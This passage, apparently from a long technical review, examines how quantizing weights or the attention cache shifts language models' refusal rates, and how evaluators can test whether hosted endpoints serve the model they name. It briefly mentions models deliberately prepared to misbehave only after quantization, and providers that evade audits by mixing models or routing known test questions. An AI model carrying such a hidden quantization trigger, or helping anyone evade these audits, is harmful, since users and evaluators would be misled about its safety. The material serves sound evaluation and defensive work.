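A language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed on 89.9%, and every flagged build stayed flagged. Nobody checked the labels by hand. The falls of 12 to 68 points use a different measure of refusal from the last column of the table. A Q3_K_S build lost 13.6 points on the first measure, but no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 on the second. Drops of 50 or 60 points would appear on any reasonable measure, but those near the 10-point threshold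 might not.

Kadadekar also noticed that refusals in the affected builds began in more varied ways. An index based on those openings flagged every dangerous build and put 23 of the other 35 in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the index on the same builds and says it needs recalibrating for any other set. A reviewer can treat a sudden variety of refusal openings as a warning, but a build without it may still be dangerous.

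All these prompts were in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compared five methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. With FP8, no safety score changed by more than 2.5 points. With GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies fell from 83% to 79% in English and from 32% to 15% in Arabic. Qwen-2.5-7B barely changed in English, but lost 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. An evaluator who plans to test in several languages therefore has to compare the builds in each of them.

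### A paired test on 400 prompts

Kaya studied fewer models in more detail: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, each as a 16-bit original, a 4-bit build and an 8-bit build that served as a control. In one test, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. In the other, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. A language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

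Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of the 400 jailbreak prompts (45.0%) at 16 bits and 139 (34.8%) at 4 bits. Both builds answered the same prompts, so Kaya could compare them prompt by prompt.

| | 4-bit build complies | 4-bit build does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit build complies | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| 16-bit build does not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The shift is (13 − 54) / 400, or −10.3 points.

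The two builds behaved alike on 333 prompts, which therefore have no bearing on the direction of the shift. If rounding had no net effect, each of the other 67 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is then about one in two million. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and a quick approximation is

z = (54 − 13) / √(54 + 13) = 5.0.

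An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as results from separate sets of prompts, would have given a z of only 3.0. Pairing removes the large variation in how hard prompts are to refuse. The 95% interval for the shift is −14.0 to −6.2 points. The 8-bit control shifted by −1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. It seems to have become warier of the jailbreak style rather than better at recognising harm.

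Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way, towards harm. It showed no clear shift on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit build continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original, with 68 prompts changing towards harm and 33 away from it. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build had produced each reply. Those labels gave a larger shift of 19.4 points, but the interval was wide (6.0 to 33.4), so the direction is better established than the size. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

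### Why one changed answer proves little

When Kaya supplied the start of the reply, Llama-3.2-3B's label changed on 104 of the 562 prompts between the 16-bit and 4-bit builds. Half the changes went in each direction, so the overall rate stayed the same. Even the 8-bit build changed the label on 10% of prompts, although it assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original.

When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Many replies in this test were close to the line between complying and refusing, so a different token early on could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

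Random sampling has a similar effect. When Kaya sampled replies instead of always taking the most probable token, 15% of labels differed between two runs of the same 16-bit weights for Qwen2.5-3B, and 19% differed for Llama-3.2-3B. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, the figures were 18% and 19%, respectively. A screenshot of a quantized model answering a request that the original declined is therefore very weak evidence that quantization caused the change.

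To detect a net shift, a team needs enough prompts. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

n = 7.84 × d / δ²,

where d is the share of labels that change in either direction and δ is the net shift. If 17% of labels change and the shift is 10 points, about 130 prompts are enough. If 10% change and the shift is 3 points, the team needs about 870.

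### The size of the error and its pattern

It may be that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would have had the same effect on these models. To test this, Kaya made 16-bit copies with artificial errors. In the group of four weights above, the rounding errors are 0, −0.028, −0.021 and 0. One kind of copy reverses their signs, so that 0.12 becomes 0.148 instead of 0.092. Another shuffles the errors within each group, and a third replaces them with random noise of the same overall size. Kaya also halved and doubled the real errors.

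| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effects of the shuffled and random errors average near zero, while the effect of the real error grows with the error's size and changes sign when the error does. This is good evidence that the direction of each shift comes from the particular pattern of rounding rather than from damage to the weights in general. The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B, where the three shuffled copies averaged about half the real shift. Individual artificial errors also moved that model's results by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a single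 error can have a sizeable effect even when the average is near zero.

The number of bits was a poor guide to the outcome, as expected if the pattern decides it. Q4_K_M and a 4-bit format with groups of 32 both use 5.00 bits per weight, but the second shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points towards harm, while Q4_K_M produced no significant shift. MXFP4, the smallest format in the study, did not change Qwen2.5-3B's rate but cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16 points. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B.

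General measures of quality also missed the change in refusals. With the halved error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. These results cover three small models and replies of at most 128 tokens, and only Kaya labelled replies by hand. They show that a capability check can miss a change in refusals, but not how often that would happen.

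### Rounding the attention cache

An engine can also round numbers that are not part of the model's files. For every token in a conversation, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. The engine keeps these lists in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is called the attention cache, or KV cache. It grows large in long conversations, so many engines can store its numbers at 8 bits or fewer. The precision is a server setting, so two teams with identical file hashes can still run the cache at different precisions.

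In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized only the KV cache of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. The table gives refusal rates for six of these models on 320 HarmBench requests.

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 35.3% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.1% | 58.1% | 35.3% | 7.2% |
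| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 8.8% |

With a 4-bit cache, 10 of the 11 models stayed within 5 points of their original refusal rate. The exception, Qwen-2.5-7B, was broken in every respect, which any capability test would reveal. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. With a 2-bit cache, every model refused less.

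At 3 bits, refusals rose clearly in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and Yi-1.5-34B. All three also refused harmless XSTest prompts more often. LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 7.6% to 30.4%, so it had lost some of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues trace part of the damage to the same problem that the unusually large weight caused in the worked example. A few cache entries are much larger than the rest, which widens the step and can wipe out small values that the model needs to refuse. The harm can be concentrated in a few layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut the share of AdvBench refusals lost at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%.

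Their main measure counts only refusals that turn into compliance, so it can show a loss even when the overall refusal rate barely changes. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B loses 50 of its 328 AdvBench refusals (15.2%), but its refusal rate falls only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so 44 other prompts must have gone from compliance to refusal. A split of 50 to 44 gives z = 0.6, which is what chance alone would produce. The model's answers changed on many prompts, but there is no sign that it refused less overall.

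The same one-way measure was 30.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B in the widely used vLLM engine with one kind of FP8 cache, and 7.1% with another kind that has more precision but less range. It was 0.2% with a simulated cache that had 256 evenly spaced levels. A review should therefore name the exact cache format, because "8-bit cache" is too vague.

### Quantization mixed with retraining

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest safety losses in the literature, from tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct quantized with four methods. Before quantization, harmful instructions succeeded against the Llama model 0.3% of the time. At 4 bits, they succeeded 16.9% of the time with LLM-QAT, 18.5% with AQLM and 42.3% with QLoRA.

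These three methods also train the model further, here on harmless conversations, so the figures reflect both the quantization and the extra training. With QLoRA, attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4, so halving the precision made almost no difference. At these precisions, the extra training probably weakened refusals more than rounding did, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. Rounding mattered more below 4 bits, where QLoRA's attack success rate rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2. When Chen and colleagues added ten harmful examples to the training data, the 4-bit rates for the three methods rose to between 71% and 85%.

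AWQ does not retrain the model. Chen and colleagues measured its headline figure of 42.4% while varying the sampling settings, a known way to weaken refusals. The 16-bit model gave 25.1% under the matching settings, so AWQ raised the figure by 17 points. Their 8-bit AWQ build was 14 points above the 16-bit model in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of 8-bit rounding elsewhere. Something other than the rounding may have differed between the builds.

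Chen and colleagues also propose a way to repair the quantized model. For each prompt, they collect a reply from the original model and one from the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's reply, updating only the weights that matter most for safety. In one test, this reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of GPU time.

A repaired build may not match the original. Al Hakim and colleagues tried another repair, which keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and so loses more than half of the memory saving. In Korean, Llama-3.1-8B replied safely to 15.2% of harmful requests at full precision, 9.6% after AWQ and 66.1% after the repair. A user may well welcome the safer replies, but an evaluator can't use such a build to study how the original behaves.

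### Why the audits disagree

The results conflict most sharply on Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate fell by 23 points in the AWQ build and 21 points in the GPTQ build. In Kaya's, the AWQ build showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often.

Both findings could be right. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ builds with Apple's MLX tools, and Kadadekar used a different set of files. If the effect depends on the particular rounding error, results from two builds with the same label can shift in opposite directions. One audit also used blunt AdvBench requests, while the other used disguised ones. Kaya got different answers from a single build by changing the prompts and the start of the reply.

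The way replies are labelled can also distort the results. For one Mistral-7B build, Kadadekar found that the refusal rate differed by 65 points depending on whether refusals were identified by a search for set phrases or by the judge. Al Hakim and colleagues tested a Gemma build that produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet two of their classifiers gave it a 100% attack success rate. They excluded the build from their later analysis, but a less careful audit might have reported a complete loss of safety.

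No quantization method is consistently the safest. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human judges, and found that the best choice at 4 bits varied. Results agree most on Q4_K_M, which changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's audit and produced no significant shift in Kaya's. It is therefore a sensible first choice for a team that has to use about 4 bits, provided they still test the build.

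### What is not known about very large models

Almost all this evidence comes from small models. Kaya's models have 3 or 4 billion parameters and the largest in Kadadekar's audit have about 7 billion, while Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, let alone the largest ones.

Some evidence suggests that larger models cope better with quantization. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues found larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. In the cache study, Qwen-2.5-72B was steady at 4 bits, while the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed. But the larger model's refusals also collapsed at 2 bits, and the study quantized the cache rather than the weights, so its results may not apply to models with quantized weights.

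The largest open-weight models differ from the tested models in more than size. Many are mixtures of experts, and the cache study included only one of these, Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters. Many also reason at length before they answer, while Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens and Xu and colleagues at 256. None of these studies can show whether small differences would build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning or whether the model would correct them along the way.

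### Deciding whether two builds match

The published evidence still applies if the team will run the same build that the tester measured, with identical weight files, tokenizer and chat template, and an engine that uses the same precision for activations and cache. If any of these differ, the team should compare the two builds on refusals as well as capability before relying on the published figures.

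| What the team will run | What it can assume | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The measured build with the same settings | Refusal and capability figures apply | Reproduce one published score to check the setup |
| The same rounded values in larger files | Almost everything applies | Confirm that the values are equal and run a short check |
| An 8-bit copy of a 16-bit reference | Figures probably apply, with exceptions | Run a paired comparison |
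| A copy at about 4 bits or fewer | Capability may hold; refusals may have moved either way | Run a paired comparison with several hundred prompts |
| A build of unknown precision | Nothing | Treat it as a different build |

The second row has some direct support. Kaya wrote the rounded 4-bit weights back into 16-bit files, and the first token of the reply matched the real 4-bit build on at least 99.5% of prompts. The shifts in refusal were within 1.4 points of those in the real build.

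For a paired comparison, the team sends the reference and the copy the same set of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and sampled capability tasks. It should convert the prompts to tokens once and send both builds the same tokens. Llama's chat template, for example, inserts today's date, so runs on different days would otherwise get different text. An 8-bit build is a useful third arm because it shows how many labels change when the rounding is too slight to matter. The judge should not know which build produced a reply, and a person should read the pairs whose labels differ.

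The team then counts the changes in each direction and calculates the shift and its interval. It should decide beforehand how large a shift it can accept. Kaya treats two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero, which is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. On the jailbreak prompts, the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by +2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +6.0. This shift is not significant, but the interval does not rule out a shift of 5 points.

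People can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization. A clean result for the original does not rule this out, so the team has to test the copy it will run.

A team may not have the hardware to run the reference version of the largest models. It can rent a machine for a day, which is enough time for a few hundred short replies, or choose a build that someone else has already measured. If it can do neither, it can still evaluate the copy, but it should report the results as the copy's and use the developer's figures only as background.

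## Whether a hosted endpoint serves the model it names

A team that uses a hosted model can check it only through the provider's disclosures, the token count on the bill and the model's replies. Since 2024, researchers have built tests from this evidence, and most cost less than a dollar per endpoint in access fees. The tests often give conflicting results for the same endpoint, largely because they measure different things.

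### What differs between providers

Many providers do not declare the precision at which they run a model. Parikh's October 2026 audit of OpenRouter covered 22 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. Providers declared a 4-bit format for five of them, an 8-bit format for two, a 16-bit format for six and no format for nine. OpenAI released this model at 4 bits, so the 16-bit endpoints probably hold the same rounded values in larger files.

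Settings vary between endpoints too. Some models can either reason before they answer or answer immediately. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on at least 99% of calls, one reasoned on 38%, and three never did. A provider can also add its own system prompt, cap reply length, or run an engine that applies the chat template incorrectly.

Providers also report errors in different ways. Li and colleagues studied hosted open-weight models and found failed requests that came back with the status code for success and an empty reply, or with an error message in place of the answer. A scoring script may count these as wrong answers, and a refusal judge may count them as refusals. Slow replies, which can exceed an evaluator's time limit, made up less than 0.3% of the total at some providers and nearly 5% at others. On average, 12.2 of 18 providers accepted OpenAI's request format for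 a given model, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. Li and colleagues did not test whether any endpoint ran the right weights.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI measured how much the provider affects a model's benchmark score. It ran gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider, and averaged four runs for each score. Every model's score depended on the provider, to varying degrees. Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3.

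Epoch traced many of the differences to faults in the service.

| Fault | Effect on the score | How an evaluator can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider turns requests away because of a rate limit | Missing answers count as wrong | Count errors separately and retry them |
| Replies arrive empty or cut off early | The final answer is missing | Log the length of each reply and why it stopped |
| The output limit is lower than advertised, or too low for the task | Long reasoning stops before the answer | Start with a task that needs a long reply |
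| The reasoning setting gets lost on the way | Low, medium and high effort score the same | Compare low and high effort on a few tasks |
| The model repeats itself until it reaches the limit | No usable answer | Read the longest replies |

The setting was lost when Epoch reached gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter. The model also needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply for GPQA Diamond, so Epoch dropped the providers with lower token limits.

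Epoch retried failed calls up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it does not normally do for its published benchmark scores. This can produce large gaps between identical models. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly but a tenth of its calls fail at random, it scores 67.5%, and a reader might blame the 7.5-point drop on heavy quantization. Small gaps may also be due to chance. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, its averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison is therefore good evidence that services differ, but it does not show that any provider altered the weights.

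### A fault in serving that looked like a weak model

*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, describes how a correct copy of Kimi K2 failed at calling tools, one of its main skills. A tool call is a structured request, such as a web search with its search terms, that the surrounding software carries out for the model. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's own service made 1,286 valid calls, while the same model on the vLLM engine made 218.

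The engineer found three faults. The engine dropped an instruction to the chat template, so the marker that opens the assistant's turn was missing and the model often failed to answer. The engineer found this by applying the template by hand and sending the finished text straight to the model, which fixed most of the failures. The engine also converted empty messages into a list, and the template then inserted the code for that list into the prompt. Finally, the program that reads tool calls accepted names in only one exact format, so it discarded valid calls that used any other.

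After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007) with no change to the weights. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and it also corrects the names of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. Its near-perfect score therefore depends on both the weights and this extra software.

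Moonshot later published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of checks for other companies' services. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, and many of these came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then found a wide gap on one benchmark between its own service and another company's, and more testing showed such gaps were common.

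The verifier has six parts:

1. A preliminary test confirms that the service enforces the right temperature and other settings. A service must pass it before the rest begin.
2. OCRBench, which takes five minutes, checks that the model can read text in images.
3. MMMU Pro tests how the service prepares more varied images.
4. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, produces long replies that can expose cache errors and damage from quantization.
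5. A tool-call test measures whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in a valid format.
6. SWE-Bench tests whole programming tasks. Moonshot has not released its version because it depends on a separate test environment.

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot publishes reference scores, such as 98.4 on AIME 2025, so an evaluator can see how far a service falls short. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is checking its competitors. None of the six parts measures refusals, which can change when capability does not, so an evaluator studying refusals would need to add its own test.

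### Model Equality Testing

A useful test of an endpoint has to compare many replies statistically. The simplest check, comparing its replies at temperature zero with those of a local copy, is unreliable because small differences in hardware and software can change a reply, just as rounding can. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports trying this check with 100 requests and two models, and the replies from commercial services never exactly matched the local ones.

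Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed such a test. The evaluator chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten replies to each from the endpoint. The evaluator also collects ten replies to each from a reference copy of the weights, with the same settings. For any two replies to the same prompt, the similarity k is the share of positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the two sources is the maximum mean discrepancy,

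MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are replies from the reference, q and q′ are replies from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources run the same model in the same way, a reply from one resembles replies from the other as much as it resembles those from its own source, and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 24% of positions on average, two endpoint replies at 30%, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 22%. The MMD is 0.24 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the evaluator shuffles the "reference" and "endpoint" labels across all the replies and computes the MMD again. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave 0.10 or more. If 4 did, p = 0.004, and the endpoint very probably differs from the reference.

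In trials with models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, its replies were unusually alike, so a lower temperature might explain part of the gap. Together AI passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, is a founder of Together AI, though the researchers say they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

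A failed test does not reveal the cause, and these results are more than two years old. Later studies suggest that differences between providers remain common. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model through OpenRouter and could distinguish the two providers in 14 of them. It also cites *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Those resellers mostly offered well-known closed models at a discount, so the figure is a poor guide to established hosts of open-weight models.

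### A test based on ranks

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder for a provider to notice. The evaluator sends the endpoint 100 ordinary user prompts, each only once, and has the reference copy answer each prompt 100 times. The evaluator then scores every reply by how unlikely its words are according to the reference copy, and finds where the endpoint's reply ranks among the reference copy's 100 replies to the same prompt.

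If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply to each prompt is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 replies should land in the top tenth. If 30 do, the endpoint chooses unlikely words too often. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far all the ranks depart from an even spread.

The rank test was better than MMD at detecting a 4-bit build of Gemma 2 9B. It also avoided a false alarm with Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which left out the space at the start of each reply. MMD compares replies character by character, so the missing space shifted every character by one position, and MMD rejected the endpoint in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD rejected it in 21% of trials.

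Neither test reliably detected 8-bit builds of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. Cai and colleagues also found that MMD detected 8-bit versions of small models less than 20% of the time, although Gao and colleagues had reported better results. Passing these tests therefore does not confirm that an endpoint runs at 16 bits.

### The same model, or the same replies?

These tests check whether an endpoint gives the same replies as the reference with the same probabilities. An endpoint can run the claimed model and still fail, because a 4-bit build, an added prompt or a different reasoning setting also changes the replies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between their 14 pairs to quantization and low-level software, and do not accuse the providers of swapping models.

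Before relying on someone else's measurements of a model, an evaluator needs to know that the hosted endpoint runs that model and that its replies match those of the model as measured. If an endpoint runs the right weights with a prompt that makes the model more cautious, the published refusal rate may be wrong for that endpoint.

Most equality tests use prompts drawn from encyclopedia text or everyday conversation, and a match on those does not establish a match on harmful requests. An evaluator can run the same test on the kind of prompts the evaluation will use, as *Real Money, Fake Models* did with AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts.

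### An audit of 96 endpoints

Parikh's one-word questions, which also linked Palmyra X5 to a Qwen model, address identity more directly. The method compares an endpoint's answers with stored profiles of 94 models and picks the profile under which those answers are most probable. For a question c and an answer a, model m contributes

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is how often m gave that answer when Parikh built its profile, N is the number of answers in the profile for that question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The 0.1 keeps an answer that a model has never given from ruling it out completely.

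Suppose an endpoint answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. One model gave that answer 6 times out of 8, another never did, and V is 20. The probability of the answer is 6.1 / 10 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 for the second, so this one answer favours the first model by 61 to 1. With answers to 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

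For the audit, Parikh chose each provider explicitly, so that OpenRouter could not switch to another, and asked all 96 questions four times. The 36,918 calls cost $7.20 and produced usable results for 96 endpoints of 13 models. Of these endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The table shows the other four. The margin is the claimed model's score minus the best alternative's score, per question. The median margin for the 92 matches was +1.6.

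| Claimed model | Closest profile | Rank of claimed model | Margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 of 94 | −7.0 | A different model |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | −2.4 | Unresolved |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | −0.9 | Reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | −0.25 | Unresolved |

There is strong evidence that the Maverick endpoint was serving Gemma 4. The model gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The provider billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, which exactly matched Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's counts were 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced them, and within a week of Parikh's report the endpoint was gone from its list. On the day of the audit, Parikh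 also sent ten calls to Maverick without naming a provider, and four came back with Gemma's token counts. An evaluator who let OpenRouter choose the provider that day could have published a Maverick score based partly on Gemma's responses.

The Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning, while other providers' endpoints reasoned on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those providers, the three that gave usable answers also matched the older Kimi K2. This suggests that the endpoint was serving K2.5 with reasoning turned off, though the test does not rule out that it was serving K2.

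Mistral ran the Mistral endpoint. The company may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or an added prompt may have changed the answers. The DeepSeek endpoint's closest match changed from one run to the next, so we can't safely conclude that it was serving Qwen or any other particular model.

Parikh also compared each endpoint's replies with the pooled replies of the same model's other providers, and 22 endpoints differed significantly. Four were the mismatches above, and the other 18 matched their claimed model. This comparison needs no reference copy of the weights, so it suits very large models, but one endpoint serving the wrong model can skew the pool. Both genuine Maverick endpoints were among the 18, probably because the pool for each included the Maverick endpoint that served Gemma.

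A match means only that the claimed model was the closest of 94 models. A version fine-tuned to refuse less would probably still match its parent, so a match gives little assurance about refusals. But the results suggest that outright substitution is rare among the hosts on OpenRouter, with one clear case in 96.

### Checking the bill for added text

A provider normally bills for every token the model reads, including text that the customer did not write. An evaluator can apply the official chat template and tokenizer to a message, count the tokens and compare the total with the number billed. If the bill exceeds the count by the same number of tokens for short and long messages, the provider has probably added a fixed piece of text. If the difference varies from message to message, as it did for the Maverick endpoint, the provider may be using a different tokenizer and therefore a different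 model.

In Parikh's audit, 19 endpoints billed more tokens than other providers of the same model for the same message, and 15 of those 19 still matched their claimed model. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 extra tokens, but only one extra when Parikh sent a system prompt, so the provider had probably set a default system prompt that a customer's own prompt replaces. The surplus at the Mistral and DeepSeek endpoints remained when Parikh sent a system prompt.

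Adding a system prompt can make an equality test report a difference even when the model's weights are unchanged. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each of five small models with itself after adding a system prompt, which was a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of 15 trials and the rank test in 8 of 15. *AgentProv* concludes that such tests can lead to false accusations against honest providers.

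With only 15 trials, the 67% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 85%. All five models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might react less to a stray space. The results are also arguably correct, since the prompt did change the replies and the tests are designed to detect such changes. But a failed test doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model.

Checking the token count first avoids much of the problem. If there is a surplus, the evaluator can send a system prompt to see whether it replaces the added text, or choose another provider. If there is no surplus, a failed equality test is more likely to come from the weights, the precision, the engine or a setting. Some added text may not show up in the count, however. Five closed models in Parikh's study correctly gave the current date although the user had not sent it and the provider had not billed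 for it.

A surplus can also have an innocent cause. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter differed from the official token count, but only nine had a constant surplus, and for five of those it was a single token. The largest was 25 tokens, for Llama 3.2 3B. Before counting, the researchers removed the date lines that Meta's template inserts, because a provider may leave them out. A provider that kept them would appear to have added text, which may explain the 25-token surplus.

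AgentProv tests which tools a model prefers. In one task, the model must schedule a meeting using one of four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. Models develop stable preferences during training, so the evaluator runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and compares how often the endpoint and the reference choose each tool. A shuffling procedure like the one for MMD gives the p-value. The 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar.

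AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of different models and gave one false alarm in the 15 trials with added prompts. It passed seven of nine live endpoints, while Model Equality Testing passed one and the rank test passed two. Only the providers know what those endpoints were running, so we can't tell from these counts which test was right. AgentProv also passed a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 7B that both of the other tests flagged. It is therefore better for checking which model an endpoint serves than for checking whether published refusal figures still apply.

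### When a provider tries to hide a change

A dishonest provider can answer some requests with the real model and the rest with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues found that MMD did no better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from an 8-bit build. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, AgentProv stopped detecting GPT-4o mini served under the name GPT-4o once the real model answered half of the requests.

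Zhang and colleagues built IRIS to detect this kind of mixing. It prompts the endpoint for random numbers and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the replies that would be unusual for the claimed model. When 30% of replies came from another model, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could already tell apart well enough.

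A provider can also recognise published test questions and send only those to the real model. The tests do not depend on particular wording, so evaluators can make this harder by writing fresh questions. In Parikh's trials, random sets of 40 questions identified the right model 89–94% of the time. Most evaluators, though, are more likely to encounter accidental faults than deliberate substitution. Ordinary checks can find the faults that Epoch, vLLM and Moonshot describe.

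### Choosing a remedy

An evaluator can run the weights itself, rent the model from its developer, or check an independent provider before using it. Hardware attestation would let the provider prove what it runs. The model runs inside a protected area of the processor that the provider cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result. The customer compares that measurement with the one expected for the published files, and so has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

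Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without this protection. It reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15% with a single request. The figures are from 2025 and cover one small model, so the slowdown may be different for a model spread over many processors. The provider also has to offer attestation, and the customer needs open serving software and published measurements to compare against. Even then, attestation would confirm only that the expected files ran, so it would not have caught the faulty template in the vLLM case.

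| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the weights | Hardware and staff time; the largest models need one or more servers with eight GPUs | The team can make its own serving mistakes |
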